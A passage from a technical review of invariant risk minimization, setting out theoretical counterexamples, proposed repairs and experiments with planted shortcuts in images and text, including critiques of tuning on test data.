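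Even where IRM and context balancing agree, another predictor can be more accurate. *Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) assumes that unlabeled examples from the new environment are available. Its method trains a model to predict label and context together, estimates from the unlabeled examples how often each combination now occurs, and adjusts the model's probabilities to match. In the third country, where cows usually stand on sand, a model adjusted with the correct frequencies would be right 90% of the time, compared with 75% for the predictor that uses only shape. In the paper's tests on colored digits and chest X-rays, the adjusted models also did better than invariant ones when the link between label and context was strong in either direction.

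## Counterexamples, and the repairs they prompted

The theorems supporting IRM assume enough suitable environments, and most also assume unlimited data and an exact solution to the two-level problem. In the counterexamples below, either some of these assumptions fail, or they hold and IRM still picks a poor predictor. The first four affect full IRM even with unlimited data, so they are failures of the principle. The later ones come from IRMv1's scalar penalty or from limited data.

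### Too few environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyzed IRM in a simple model of classification. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, in the same proportions everywhere. Each example has $d_c$ stable features $z_c$ and $d_e$ spurious features $z_e$, all with Gaussian noise:

$$z_c\sim\mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I),\qquad z_e\sim\mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I)$$

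Only $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ depend on the environment. The learner receives a mixture of all these features and could in principle recover each one from it.

Suppose the mixture and $\Phi$ are both linear. If there are more training environments than spurious dimensions, then except in degenerate cases, every invariant predictor with a non-zero classifier ignores the spurious features. Otherwise, IRM's solution relies on spurious features if the means $\mu_e$ are linearly independent.

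For example, suppose one stable feature has a mean of $+1$ for cows and $-1$ for camels. Two spurious features, the greenness of the ground and the cloudiness of the sky, have means of $(1,3)$ for cows in the first country and $(3,1)$ in the second, with opposite signs for camels. All three features have noise of variance 1, and the two animals are equally common. Greenness and cloudiness are each unstable clues, but their sum has a mean of 4 for cows in both countries. In a third country, absent from the training data, the spurious features have means of $(-1,-3)$ for cows.

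| Features kept | Error in both training countries | Error in the third country |
|---|---|---|
| Stable feature | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Sum of the spurious features | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| Stable feature and sum | 0.1% | 99.0% |

All three rows satisfy the IRM constraint, even with unrestricted classifiers, and IRM selects the last because it has the lowest risk. REx would not help, because the risks are also equal across the two training countries. Another training country would show that the sum is not stable, unless its two means also added up to 4. In general, if the noise is the same everywhere, some combination of $d_e$ spurious features will look stable across $d_e$ environments, but normally not across $d_e+1$.

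The middle row illustrates another result, in which Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that an invariant predictor can use only spurious features and still make fewer errors than the best stable predictor. This happens in every training environment where the combined spurious signal is stronger, relative to its noise, than the stable signal, provided the classes are not too unbalanced.

Arjovsky and colleagues had shown that a certain number of environments is enough, but not what happens with fewer. The new result gives an exact threshold, though only for this model. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data such as images to have far more spurious dimensions than there are environments available.

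Kamath and colleagues found a more hopeful case, in which almost any two environments are enough to identify all the predictors that full IRM should accept. This holds when inputs and labels can take only finitely many values and the probability of each combination is an analytic function of some underlying parameter, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. The result explains why two countries were enough in the cows and camels example, where the only clues were shape and landscape.

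If the probabilities are only continuous in the parameter, even infinitely many environments may not be enough. In one example, only the shortcut's reliability varies across the training environments, and the stable feature's reliability starts to change just beyond them. The positive result also requires exact probabilities. Photographs have so many possible values that some spurious features could be so close to invariant that no realistic dataset would reveal the difference.

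### When the input reveals its environment

Adding environments does not help if each input reveals where it came from. We have seen this with watermarked photographs, and with grass and sand as environments. Jin, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2020), in *Enforcing Predictive Invariance across Structured Biomedical Domains*, prove a general version. They assume that one can infer the environment from the input, and they call features *label-preserving* if these keep all the information about the label:

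$$p(y\mid\Phi(x))=p(y\mid x,e)$$

The ERM predictor on such features makes the best possible prediction for every input in every environment, so it already satisfies the unrestricted IRM constraint. Because it also has the lowest possible risk, it solves IRM as well as ERM.

This situation is common in chemistry. Researchers often group molecules by their *scaffold*, the core that remains after removing the side chains, and test whether a model works on new scaffolds. A molecule's structure determines its scaffold, so the input always reveals the environment. In one toxicity dataset, 75% of the roughly 1,600 scaffolds had only one molecule. Camera traps pose a similar problem because the fixed background can identify the camera.

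As a repair, Jin and colleagues hold out one environment at a time. For each environment $e$, they train one classifier $w_e$ on that environment and another, $w_{-e}$, on all the others. They then penalize the *regret*, the difference between the two risks in the held-out environment:

$$R^e(w_{-e}\circ\Phi)-R^e(w_e\circ\Phi)$$

In the watermark example, a classifier trained only on the first country's photographs is given no examples of the second watermark. It may therefore do badly on the second country's photographs, in which case its regret there would be high.

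The method depends on limiting how flexible the classifiers are. A very flexible classifier can behave arbitrarily on feature values it has never seen, so the regret could be high even for a stable feature. For example, the method could penalize the animal's shape if each country had different breeds of cattle.

Jin and colleagues tested regret minimization on twelve chemical properties, training on molecules with up to seven atoms and testing on molecules with nine. It had lower error than IRM on all twelve, and IRM had higher error than ERM on nine. On three classification datasets from medicinal chemistry, regret minimization did about as well as the other methods. A version that also perturbs the features in directions linked to the scaffold did better on them.

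### When the stable features already determine the label

IRM can also fail when the stable features fully determine the label. Suppose an animal's shape always identifies it. Once the shape is known, neither the landscape nor the country adds any information, so a $\Phi$ that keeps both shape and landscape satisfies the constraint. Its risk is the same as for shape alone, so IRM does not favor discarding the landscape.

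Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call such stable features *fully informative*. They argue that most human-labeled datasets have such features, because people look at the object rather than its background. Blurred images are an exception, because people may use the background to identify the object.

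Their simplest example has a stable feature $x_1$, which equals the label, and a spurious feature $x_2$, which usually matches it. Both are 0 or 1. Consider the rule that predicts 1 when

$$x_1+0.5\,x_2>0.75$$

This rule is right for all four combinations of $x_1$ and $x_2$, so it makes no errors in any training environment, however many there are. But suppose $x_2$ measures greenness, 1 means a cow, and a new photograph shows a camel on ground twice as green as any in the training data. Then $x_1=0$ and $x_2=2$, so the left side is 1 and the rule predicts a cow.

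The rule only fails on inputs outside the *support* of the training data, the set of values that occur there. Ahuja and colleagues prove three results about this for linear classification:

- If new environments can contain new values of the stable features, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee the lowest possible error. When there is a gap between the classes, several boundaries fit the training data equally well, and new examples may fall where these boundaries disagree.
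- If every combination of stable and spurious values in the new environments also occurs in training, both ERM and IRM succeed.
- If only the stable features stay within their training range, both ERM and IRM can fail.

Linear regression is easier, because a line fitted over one range also determines the values outside it.

For the third case, they add an *information bottleneck*, which favors predictors whose output has low entropy. In the example, $x_1$ is equally often 0 and 1, so its entropy is 1 bit. If $x_2$ matches it 90% of the time, the two together have an entropy of 1.47 bits. Keeping only $x_2$ also gives an entropy of 1 bit, but the predicted label is then wrong in 10% of cases. The lowest-entropy representation without errors is therefore $x_1$ alone.

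Entropy is hard to minimize directly. For a given variance, a Gaussian has the highest entropy of any continuous distribution, so the variance sets an upper limit on the entropy. The training method therefore adds the variance of the output to IRMv1:

$$\min_\Phi\ \sum_e\Big(R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2+\gamma\operatorname{Var}(\Phi)\Big)$$

The bottleneck cannot replace the invariance constraint. Suppose the label depends on whether two stable bits are equal, with some noise, while a single spurious bit matches the label more often. The two stable bits have an entropy of 2 bits and the spurious one at most 1, so the bottleneck favors the spurious bit. Ahuja and colleagues prove that the combined method succeeds whether or not the stable features are fully informative. ERM with the bottleneck succeeds only when they are, and IRM without the bottleneck only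 when they are not. Each result has its own conditions, such as enough environments in general position when the stable features are not fully informative.

Balancing the two penalties is difficult in practice. On a simulated classification test with fully informative features and three environments, the error rate was 42% for ERM, 45% for IRM, and 0% for both ERM with the bottleneck and the combined method. With six environments, the error rate was 2% for ERM with the bottleneck, but it rose to 43% for the combined method.

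### Choosing between two invariant predictors

Even if IRM identifies exactly the right set of invariant predictors, it may pick a bad one. In an example by Kamath and colleagues, the label is $+1$ or $-1$, and two features take the values $-1$, 0 and 1. Given either feature alone, the average label is 0.3 times the feature's value in every environment, so each feature is invariant. The two together are not invariant, because the way they combine changes between environments.

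The environments also differ in how often the second feature is zero, and a zero gives no information about the label. With half the squared error as the loss, the two predictors have risks of

$$R^e(0.3X_1)=0.47,\qquad R^e(0.3X_2)=0.47+0.09\,\theta_e$$

Here $\theta_e$ lies between $-1/6$ and $1/3$, and a larger value means more zeros. If $\theta_e$ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects the second feature. But as $\theta_e$ approaches $1/3$, that feature becomes almost always zero, and its risk rises to 0.5, the same as for a model that always predicts zero. The first feature would have kept the risk at 0.47 in every environment.

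This happens because IRM requires the best classifier to be the same in every environment but lets the risk vary. One could instead require the joint distribution of label and features to be the same in every environment, which would make the risk the same too. Kamath and colleagues consider this too strict, because no features could meet it if label proportions differed between environments.

### The two-bit problem

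The next counterexample concerns the penalty rather than the principle. The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the two inputs are noisy copies of it. $X_1$ has the wrong sign with probability $\alpha$ in every environment, while $X_2$ has the wrong sign with probability $\beta_e$, which varies between environments. $X_1$ is like the shape of a handwritten digit, and $X_2$ is like its color.

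Kamath and colleagues set $\alpha=0.1$ and use two training environments, with $\beta_e=0.2$ and $\beta_e=0.25$. They compare ERM, full IRM and IRM with linear classifiers, the form that IRMv1 approximates. Each solution is a weighted sum of the two inputs. The last three columns give half the squared error, computed from exact probabilities instead of samples.

| Method | Weight on $X_1$ | Weight on $X_2$ | $\beta_e=0.2$ | $\beta_e=0.25$ | $\beta_e=0.9$ (new) |
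|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with linear classifiers | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Full IRM works as intended, but the linear form relies on the color even more than ERM does and has a higher loss in the new environment.

The linear form only checks whether multiplying all predictions by a common factor would lower the risk. When shape and color are both $+1$, its solution predicts 0.956, but the true average label in the first environment is 0.946. When shape is $+1$ and color is $-1$, it predicts 0.294, but the true average is 0.385. The first prediction is too large and the second too small, so a common factor would improve one and worsen the other, and these effects on the risk cancel exactly.

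Bottou worked out when such solutions exist. Let $a=1-2\alpha$, which is 0.8 here, and write the predictor as $w_1X_1+w_2X_2$. Subtracting the condition for one environment from the condition for the other gives

$$w_2\,(2a\,w_1-1)=0$$

One way to satisfy this is $w_2=0$, which leads to the correct predictor or to zero. The other is $w_1=1/(2a)$, which leads to

$$w_2=\pm\sqrt{\tfrac12-\tfrac{1}{4a^2}}$$

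This is a real, non-zero number only if $a^2>1/2$. For a stable feature that is right more often than not, this means $\alpha$ must be below about 0.146, so the false solutions appear only when the stable feature is reliable. The original colored-digit experiment used $\alpha = 0.25$, so the scalar penalty had no such solutions there.

Adding environments does not help, because the false solutions are the same for every $\beta_e$. The linear form selects the one in the table whenever the average $\beta_e$ in training is at most about 0.28. Increasing $\lambda$ does not help either, because IRMv1's weight on $X_2$ rises steadily with it, from ERM's 0.25 to 0.33. Cross-entropy leads to the same kind of failure when $\alpha$ is below about 0.077.

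All three predictors in the table give $X_1$ more weight than $X_2$, so the sign of their output always follows $X_1$, and all three would be right 90% of the time in the new environment. ERM generalizes better than the linear form here only in that its loss is lower and its confidence matches the truth better. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on colored digits with these proportions, IRMv1 lost its usual advantage over ERM but did not do clearly worse.

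### Comparing environments directly

*The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, by Dongsung Huh and Avinash Baidya, traces this failure to the fact that IRM compares environments only indirectly. For squared error, IRM requires in each environment separately that the average label for a given prediction $f(X)$ equal that prediction. The average labels in two environments agree only because both must equal the same prediction.

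The scalar penalty weakens this requirement to

$$\mathbb{E}_e[f(X)\,Y]=\mathbb{E}_e[f(X)^2]$$

The right side now also depends on the environment, so both sides can change together. For the false solution in the two-bit problem, both sides equal 0.70 in the first environment and 0.67 in the second, so the predictor passes even though its relationship with the label has changed.

Their alternative, called MRI, swaps the roles of label and prediction. It requires the average prediction for each label, $\mathbb{E}_e[f(X)\mid Y]$, to be the same in every environment. The practical version only compares one number per environment:

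$$\mathbb{E}_{e}[f(X)\,Y]=\mathbb{E}_{e'}[f(X)\,Y]$$

In the two-bit problem, this number is $0.8w_1+0.6w_2$ in the first environment and $0.8w_1+0.5w_2$ in the second. They are equal only if $w_2=0$, so the false solutions disappear. The condition is also linear in the weights, so for a linear model with a convex loss, every local minimum is global. Huh and Baidya prove that the condition removes every spurious feature from a linear predictor when the environments are in general position and outnumber the spurious dimensions. Rosenfeld and colleagues found the same threshold for IRM, but Huh and Baidya's proof does not need Gaussian noise.

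MRI requires a stronger assumption, that the distributions of the label and of the stable features are the same in every environment. The river example violates this assumption because the river's level varies more in one environment than in the other. For a rule $aX_1+bX_2$, MRI compares the value of $s(a+2b)$ across environments. This value is the same at $s=10$ and $s=20$ only if $a=-2b$, and the best rule with $a=-2b$ always predicts zero. MRI therefore rejects the rainfall rule that IRM finds.

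MRI did better than IRMv1 in experiments where the assumption holds. Huh and Baidya created images of two overlapping wave patterns, a coarse one whose direction is a stable clue to the label and a fine one whose direction is a spurious clue. With an augmented Lagrangian, MRI's test loss was 0.46 on the regression task and 0.47 on the classification task, the same as an oracle's trained without the spurious correlation. IRMv1's losses were 0.62 and 0.51.

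MRI also had a lower loss than IRMv1 on two sets of colored digits, but their accuracies differed by no more than about one percentage point. As in the two-bit problem, a predictor that ignores the color has the same accuracy as one that merely gives it less weight than the shape. Neither method did significantly better than ERM on two collections of natural photographs. Huh and Baidya suspect this is because the environments overlap too little.

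### A shortcut outside the training data

With a nonlinear $\Phi$, a predictor can have a tiny penalty and still rely on spurious features wherever the training data are sparse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct one in three steps, using the same Gaussian features as before:

1. Draw a ball around the mean of the spurious features for each class in each training environment, large enough to contain nearly all the examples.
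2. Inside the balls, let $\Phi$ output only the stable features.
3. Outside them, let $\Phi$ output all the features, and use the ERM classifier.

On the training data, this predictor is almost identical to the best stable one. If all the spurious features have a variance of 1, the share of training examples on which the two can differ is at most

$$p=\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{d_e}{8}\min\{\epsilon-1,\ (\epsilon-1)^2\}\Big)$$

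Here $\epsilon>1$ sets the size of the balls. With 1,000 spurious dimensions and $\epsilon=1.5$, $p$ is about $3\times10^{-14}$. The IRM penalty shrinks in proportion to $p^2$, and distinguishing the two predictors would take exponentially many examples.

In a new environment, most examples may fall outside all the balls. An example typically lies about $\sqrt{d_e}$ from its own mean. If there are ten training environments and the new mean is $4.2\sqrt{d_e}$ from each training mean, the constructed predictor agrees with ERM on more than 99.9% of the new examples. If the training environments are also similar enough and the spurious link reverses strongly enough, its error rate on the new examples is about 97.5% or more.

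This failure comes from the penalty and from limited data. The predictor would violate the exact constraint, because the ERM classifier is not optimal in each environment outside the balls. The theorem shows only that the IRMv1 objective could have nearly the same value for this predictor as for the right one. It does not show that training would find such a predictor.

Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM does not improve on ERM in this setting. They argue that ERM already works when new environments resemble the old ones, and that IRM also fails when they don't. The two-bit problem shows that this argument does not hold in general. Every environment in that problem contains all four combinations of shape and color, so no example is unfamiliar. When the correlation between color and label reverses, ERM's loss rises but full IRM's stays the same. IRM can therefore help when environments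 contain the same kinds of input but differ in how those inputs relate to the label.

### Limited samples and large networks

Limited data cause problems even for simple models, because sampling noise makes every correlation differ slightly between environments. As a result, usually no useful predictor is exactly invariant in the sample. Kamath and colleagues illustrate this with three two-bit environments in which $\alpha$ is always 0.25. With these values, IRM finds the right predictor. When they change $\alpha$ to 0.245, 0.255 and 0.251, with similar small changes to $\beta_e$, IRM with linear classifiers selects the model that always predicts zero. IRMv1 is robust to the noise at small values of $\lambda$, but switches abruptly to the zero predictor as $\lambda$ grows. A suitable $\lambda$ therefore depends on the amount of data, and Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to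 choose it.

Large networks have the opposite problem, that the penalty becomes too easy to satisfy. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, by Kotaro Yoshida and Konstantinos Slavakis, proves a simple bound. If the total training risk is at most $\delta$, then in every training environment

$$\big|\nabla_w R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big|^2\le 2L\,\delta$$

Here $L$ limits how quickly the slope of the risk can change with $w$. If the slope is $g$, changing $w$ by $g/L$ lowers the risk by at least $g^2/(2L)$. Since the risk can't fall below zero, a low risk implies a small slope. A network that memorizes its training examples therefore has almost no penalty, whichever features it uses.

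*Bayesian IRM*, published in 2022, is meant to reduce this overfitting. It uses a *posterior distribution* over each parameter rather than the single value that ordinary training produces. This distribution assigns a probability to each possible value given the data. With few examples it is wide, so a chance fit to one environment has less influence. Bayesian IRM encourages the posterior distributions to be invariant across environments. In tests by Yoshida and Slavakis on four image datasets, it raised average accuracy only slightly, from 68.2% for IRMv1 to 68.8%.

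Their own repair, distribution extrapolation, applies the idea behind REx to the penalty instead of the risk. It starts from the modified penalty that squares the derivative for each example before averaging. One version chooses the environment weights, some possibly negative, that make the total penalty largest. The other sums the penalties and also penalizes their variance across environments.

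Both versions make it harder to satisfy the penalty in one environment and neglect it in another. But a network that memorizes all its training data would still have almost no penalty, because the derivative for each example also shrinks as its loss approaches zero.

Yoshida and Slavakis first tested the method on a simulated regression problem with five stable and five spurious features, where a number $e$ sets the amount of variation in each environment. The table shows the mean squared error in the coefficients for IRMv1 and for the version that maximizes the penalty. The correct coefficients are 1 for stable features and 0 for spurious ones.

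| Training environments | Stable, IRMv1 | Stable, extrapolation | Spurious, IRMv1 | Spurious, extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e=0.2$ and $2$ | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| $e=0.2$ and $1$ | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| $e=0.2$ and $0.6$ | 1.42 | 1.01 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

The clearest gain is in the second row. In the first row, the results varied so much between runs that the difference may be due to chance. In the last row, the environments are so similar that both methods fail. A model with all coefficients at zero would score 1 on the stable features and 0 on the spurious ones, which is better than either method.

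On the four image datasets, the variance version raised IRMv1's average accuracy from 68.2% to 69.3% and Bayesian IRM's from 68.8% to 69.5%. The version that maximizes the penalty lowered the averages to 68.0% and 67.6%. Yoshida and Slavakis suggest that in a large network, the environment with the largest penalty changes often and abruptly, which makes training unstable. ERM averaged only 48.4% because it did poorly on two datasets with artificial colors, but on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it reached 76.7%, higher than any of the nine IRM variants in the comparison.

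## Experiments on data built to contain a shortcut

When researchers build a shortcut into a dataset, they know which features a model should use and what accuracy those features alone allow. So they can measure how much a trained model relies on the shortcut, which is rarely possible with natural photographs. But they also know what the shortcut is before they divide the data into environments, and someone with a new problem usually doesn't know this.

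### Regressions with known coefficients

Arjovsky and colleagues began with a larger version of the river example, with ten causes of $Y$, ten effects of it, and random coefficients. Three choices with two options each gave eight set-ups:

- The model receives either the variables themselves or a scrambled version, in which each input mixes causes and effects.
- A hidden variable influences the causes, the effects and $Y$, or there is no such variable.
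- Either the noise in $Y$ changes between environments, or the noise in its effects does.

The three training environments had noise with standard deviations of 0.2, 2 and 5. For each method, the team compared the estimated coefficients of the causes with their true values, and those of the effects with zero. IRMv1 had the smallest errors of both kinds in all eight set-ups, and in most cases its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. Invariant causal prediction, the older method that tests subsets of variables, rejected most variables as causes, so it made small errors on the effects but large ones on the causes.

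The experiments put the older method at a disadvantage. Its basic form assumes that the causes are among the observed variables, that no hidden variable interferes, and that the noise in $Y$ never changes, but only one of the eight set-ups meets all three conditions. The comparison with ERM is more informative, particularly because the team chose $\lambda$ by validating on the noisiest training environment, without using a separate test environment. This choice may still have helped IRM in half of the set-ups, because the effects of $Y$ are least useful for prediction in that environment, so validating there favors models that ignore them.

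### Colored MNIST

The best-known test of IRM uses the handwritten digits of MNIST. Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST in three steps:

1. Give each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip this label with a probability of 25%. The result is the label that the model has to predict.
3. Color the digit red if the final label is 1 and green if it is 0, but swap the color with probability $p^e$.

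The swap probability $p^e$ is 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment. Color therefore matches the label in 80% of the images in the first training environment, 90% in the second and 10% in the test environment.

The label noise in the second step makes color a better predictor than the digit's shape in training. Shape matches the label only 75% of the time, compared with an average of 85% for color, and when the two disagree, color is right almost twice as often. Without the noise, shape would determine the label completely, and ERM could reach 100% accuracy without using color. The noise also helps IRM, because IRM's constraint gives no reason to discard color when shape alone determines the label.

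These are the accuracies in percent. The rows for fixed rules follow from the construction, and the others are averages over ten runs.

| Model or rule | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the color | 85 | 10 |
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on grayscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Always follow the shape | 75 | 75 |

No rule based only on shape and color can exceed 85% in training, so ERM must also have memorized some individual images. Its test accuracy of 17.1% is close to the 10% of a pure color rule. IRM's test accuracy was about six points below that of the grayscale model, which gets no color information. It was also about four points below IRM's own training accuracy, which suggests that IRM used color a little. However, IRM's test accuracy varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points.

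Arjovsky and colleagues also plotted how often the label was 1 for each value of the model's output. IRM's curves for the different environments were closer together than ERM's, but they separated at extreme outputs. The team suspected that there were too few images with such outputs to detect small differences between the environments.

### Tuning with the answer in view

IRMv1 needs a value for $\lambda$ and, in practice, a time to switch the penalty on and a time to stop training. Arjovsky and colleagues do not explain how they chose these for Colored MNIST. The choice matters because the usual method, keeping the model that scores best on held-out training images, would select the wrong model. On those images, a model that predicts from color scores about 85%, while one that predicts from shape scores 75%.

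Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, measured the effect. They trained each method with 20 random combinations of settings, chose the best combination in three different ways, and repeated the whole procedure three times. These are the accuracies in the environment where the color is reversed:

| Data used to choose the settings | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
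| Held-back images from the training environments | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| Each training environment in turn, after training on the other | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Images from the test environment | 30.0 | 65.2 |

With either of the first two rules, IRM does no better than a model that always follows the color. There are only two training environments, so holding one out under the second rule leaves IRM with nothing to compare, even though that rule looks better suited to the problem. IRM's advantage appears only when test data are used for model selection, which also triples ERM's accuracy.

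Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider tuning on test data an invalid way to compare methods, and argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. But the practice is common for Colored MNIST. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) calls a validation set from the test environment "the standard" for this dataset and adds that earlier work had also used test results to choose which settings to try. Kamath and colleagues found that IRMv1 clearly beat ERM in test loss, but choosing a model by its results in the training environments would have selected one worse than always predicting zero. Ahuja and colleagues reported that on one variant of the dataset, IRM and both of their information-bottleneck methods worked only when tuned on test data.

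*Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) ran into the same difficulty when it compared its method's validation risk, measured in the training environments, with the method's test risk, measured in the reversed environment. Many saved versions of the model had a validation risk of about 0.35 to 0.42 and a much lower test risk of about 0.22 to 0.30. But versions with the same validation risk often had very different test risks, so validation risk was a poor guide to which version to keep.

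The timing of the penalty matters as much as its strength, $\lambda$. The original recipe imposes the large penalty only after 190 training steps, as Ahuja and colleagues note in their comparison of ERM and IRM. In *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022) varied the length of this initial phase of ordinary training for nine methods, including IRMv1. All nine failed at each of five penalty strengths when the phase was skipped, and accuracy could fall by more than 20 points when it ran too long. Even with the penalty strength and stopping time chosen on test data, IRMv1 reached only 54.0% accuracy from a random start, compared with 68.9% after ordinary training whose length the team also chose on test data.

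The same team then started IRMv1 from the right answer, a network trained on images without color. They continued training on the colored images with the largest penalty in their range, and test accuracy fell as the network began to use color. Someone watching the test accuracy could stop before the decline, but the training environments alone give little reason to stop, because color improves accuracy in them.

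Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou reduced this problem by preparing the features in advance. Their method trains several networks in turn, each required to do well on examples that earlier ones got wrong, and then combines what they learned into one set of features. With these features frozen, IRMv1 reached 69.9%, while ERM still reached only 35.6%. This suggests that much of IRMv1's difficulty on this dataset comes from having to learn the shape while also satisfying the penalty. They again chose the penalty strength using test data.

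Results obtained this way show that the IRMv1 objective can lead a network to ignore most of the color, but not that someone without test data would find the settings that make this happen.

### A harder version with three colors

In *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built CMNIST+, a version of the dataset on which IRM does much worse. In the first training environment, 90% of the digits have label 1, compared with 10% in the second. Green usually goes with label 1 in the first environment, blue usually goes with label 1 in the second, and red usually goes with label 0 in both. A parameter $\rho$ sets how reliable these links are. In the test environment, the labels are equally common, and red appears on 80% of the digits with label 1 and 20% of those with label 0.

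The label noise is again 25%, so shape still predicts the label correctly 75% of the time. But the colors now help to identify the environment, and knowing the environment is enough to predict the label with 90% accuracy. Guo and colleagues argue that a network can therefore satisfy IRM by using color to identify an image's environment, much as in the watermark example. This is hardly possible in the original dataset, because the labels are balanced and each color is almost equally common in both training environments.

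The table gives test accuracies in percent. The team selected models using only data from the training environments.

| Method | $\rho=0.8$ | $\rho=0.85$ | $\rho=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.2 | 27.8 | 24.6 |
| IRM | 58.0 | 50.6 | 49.3 |
| IRM with matched features (adversarial version) | 70.2 | 63.9 | 49.3 |
| Grayscale model | 73.1 | 73.5 | 73.6 |

IRM still beats ERM, but from $\rho=0.85$ onward it does about as well as guessing. As the training data changed gradually from the original dataset to CMNIST+, IRM's accuracy also fell gradually.

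The argument about identifying the environment explains only part of this failure. Shape also violates the IRM constraint because the label proportions differ so much between the environments, so an exact version of IRM would reject shape too. In this dataset, label 1 stands for the digits 0 to 4, and an image of one of these digits has label 1 with probability 0.96 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second.

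Balancing the labels within each environment fixes this, because both probabilities become 0.75. But when Guo and colleagues balanced them by repeating examples of the rarer label, IRM's test accuracy did not improve. The red digits may explain why. At $\rho=0.9$, red appears on 5% of the digits with label 1 and 90% of those with label 0, in both training environments. Once the labels are balanced, whether a digit is red is an invariant feature that predicts the label with 92.5% accuracy, so the IRM objective favors using it, and the two training environments contain no evidence that it is spurious. In the test environment the link is reversed, and predicting from it gives only 20% accuracy.

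The team's remedy adds a penalty that pushes the features of each class toward the same distribution in every environment. This helped at $\rho=0.8$ and $0.85$ but not at $0.9$. Without IRM, the added penalty gave only 23% to 30%. That fits the explanation above, because within each class red is equally common in both environments, so redness also satisfies this penalty. It is less clear why the combination helps, since exact IRM on the unbalanced data would reject both redness and shape. The gain presumably comes from how the two penalties interact during training.

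### Shortcuts planted in text

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested whether IRM's success depends on how a shortcut arises. They used three collections of text: 100,000 Amazon book reviews labeled as helpful or unhelpful, 127,600 news articles on four subjects, and 87,533 film descriptions labeled as thriller or romance. In each collection, they created a shortcut in three ways:

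- **A feature produced by the label.** They inserted a word that depended on the label before every common function word, such as "the" or "of". In the book reviews, for example, the inserted word was "moon" or "sun". It matched the label in 70% of texts in one training environment, 90% in the other and none at test.
- **A hidden common cause.** A hidden variable influenced the label, and the inserted word followed that variable. The word was wrong about the variable in 1% and 10% of training texts, and in all test texts.
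- **Biased selection.** They inserted nothing and instead chose which texts to include. Helpful book reviews, for example, mostly had high star ratings, and romances mostly had long descriptions. These typical cases made up 70% and 90% of the two training environments and none of the test set.

All the models used DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019 with about 66 million parameters. The team kept it frozen and trained only one linear layer on top of its output, so ERM and IRMv1 adjusted the same parameters and differed only in their objective. The table gives test accuracies in percent, averaged over three runs, with ERM first and IRMv1 second.

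| Shortcut | Book reviews | News articles | Film descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produced by the label | 11.7 → 67.2 | 41.7 → 79.8 | 14.7 → 72.8 |
| Hidden common cause | 50.1 → 63.8 | 24.4 → 69.9 | 62.2 → 69.1 |
| Biased selection | 54.4 → 72.1 | 75.6 → 83.6 | 20.9 → 70.1 |

IRMv1 did better in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, but on new texts that still contained the training shortcut, it did worse in all nine, by 2.2 to 11.7 points. The film descriptions matter for the dispute about causes and effects because Grunenwald and colleagues treat genre as a cause of the text. IRM could work there because they kept the genres equally common in every environment.

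Two further tests varied the difficulty. The first changed how much the shortcut's reliability differed between the training environments. Even a small difference was often enough for IRMv1 to start rejecting the shortcut, and larger differences generally improved its accuracy. The second changed the amount of label noise. For book reviews with inserted words, ERM's accuracy fell from 41.2% without noise to 6.1% with 25% noise, while IRMv1's stayed between 67% and 68%. As in Colored MNIST, ERM relies more on the shortcut when the labels are noisier.

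IRM did not always beat ERM when there was no label noise. For news articles with inserted words, ERM reached 80.7%, while IRMv1 reached 73.3% with $\lambda=100$, the value used in the main results. Using $\lambda=75$ would have given 80.9%. The team chose 100 because it gave the best or nearly the best test accuracy in most settings, so this study, too, tuned IRM with test data. The gains in the nine main comparisons are mostly too large to be explained by this tuning, since IRMv1 beat ERM by a wide margin at every value of $\lambda$ in most of the settings with noise.

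The results for hidden common causes are less reliable. In the table reporting the search for $\lambda$, ERM beats the best IRMv1 result by 0.9 to 3.3 points in all 12 settings of this kind. Grunenwald and colleagues nevertheless write in the accompanying text that IRM was consistently better. They also do not explain why ERM's accuracy on news articles is between 78% and 88% in that table but 24.4% in the main results.

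### Shortcuts that carry meaning

An inserted "moon" has nothing to do with whether a review is helpful, so Grunenwald and colleagues also tried two shortcuts that language models associate with real meanings.

Bias in Bios is a collection of about 397,000 short biographies labeled with a profession and a gender. The team selected ten pairs of professions, such as physician and nurse, and chose biographies so that each person's gender was the more common one for their profession in 99% of cases in one training environment, 80% in the other, and none at test. They added 25% label noise in training because the text otherwise reveals the profession too easily. IRMv1 improved accuracy for every pair and raised the average from 43.4% to 78.8%.

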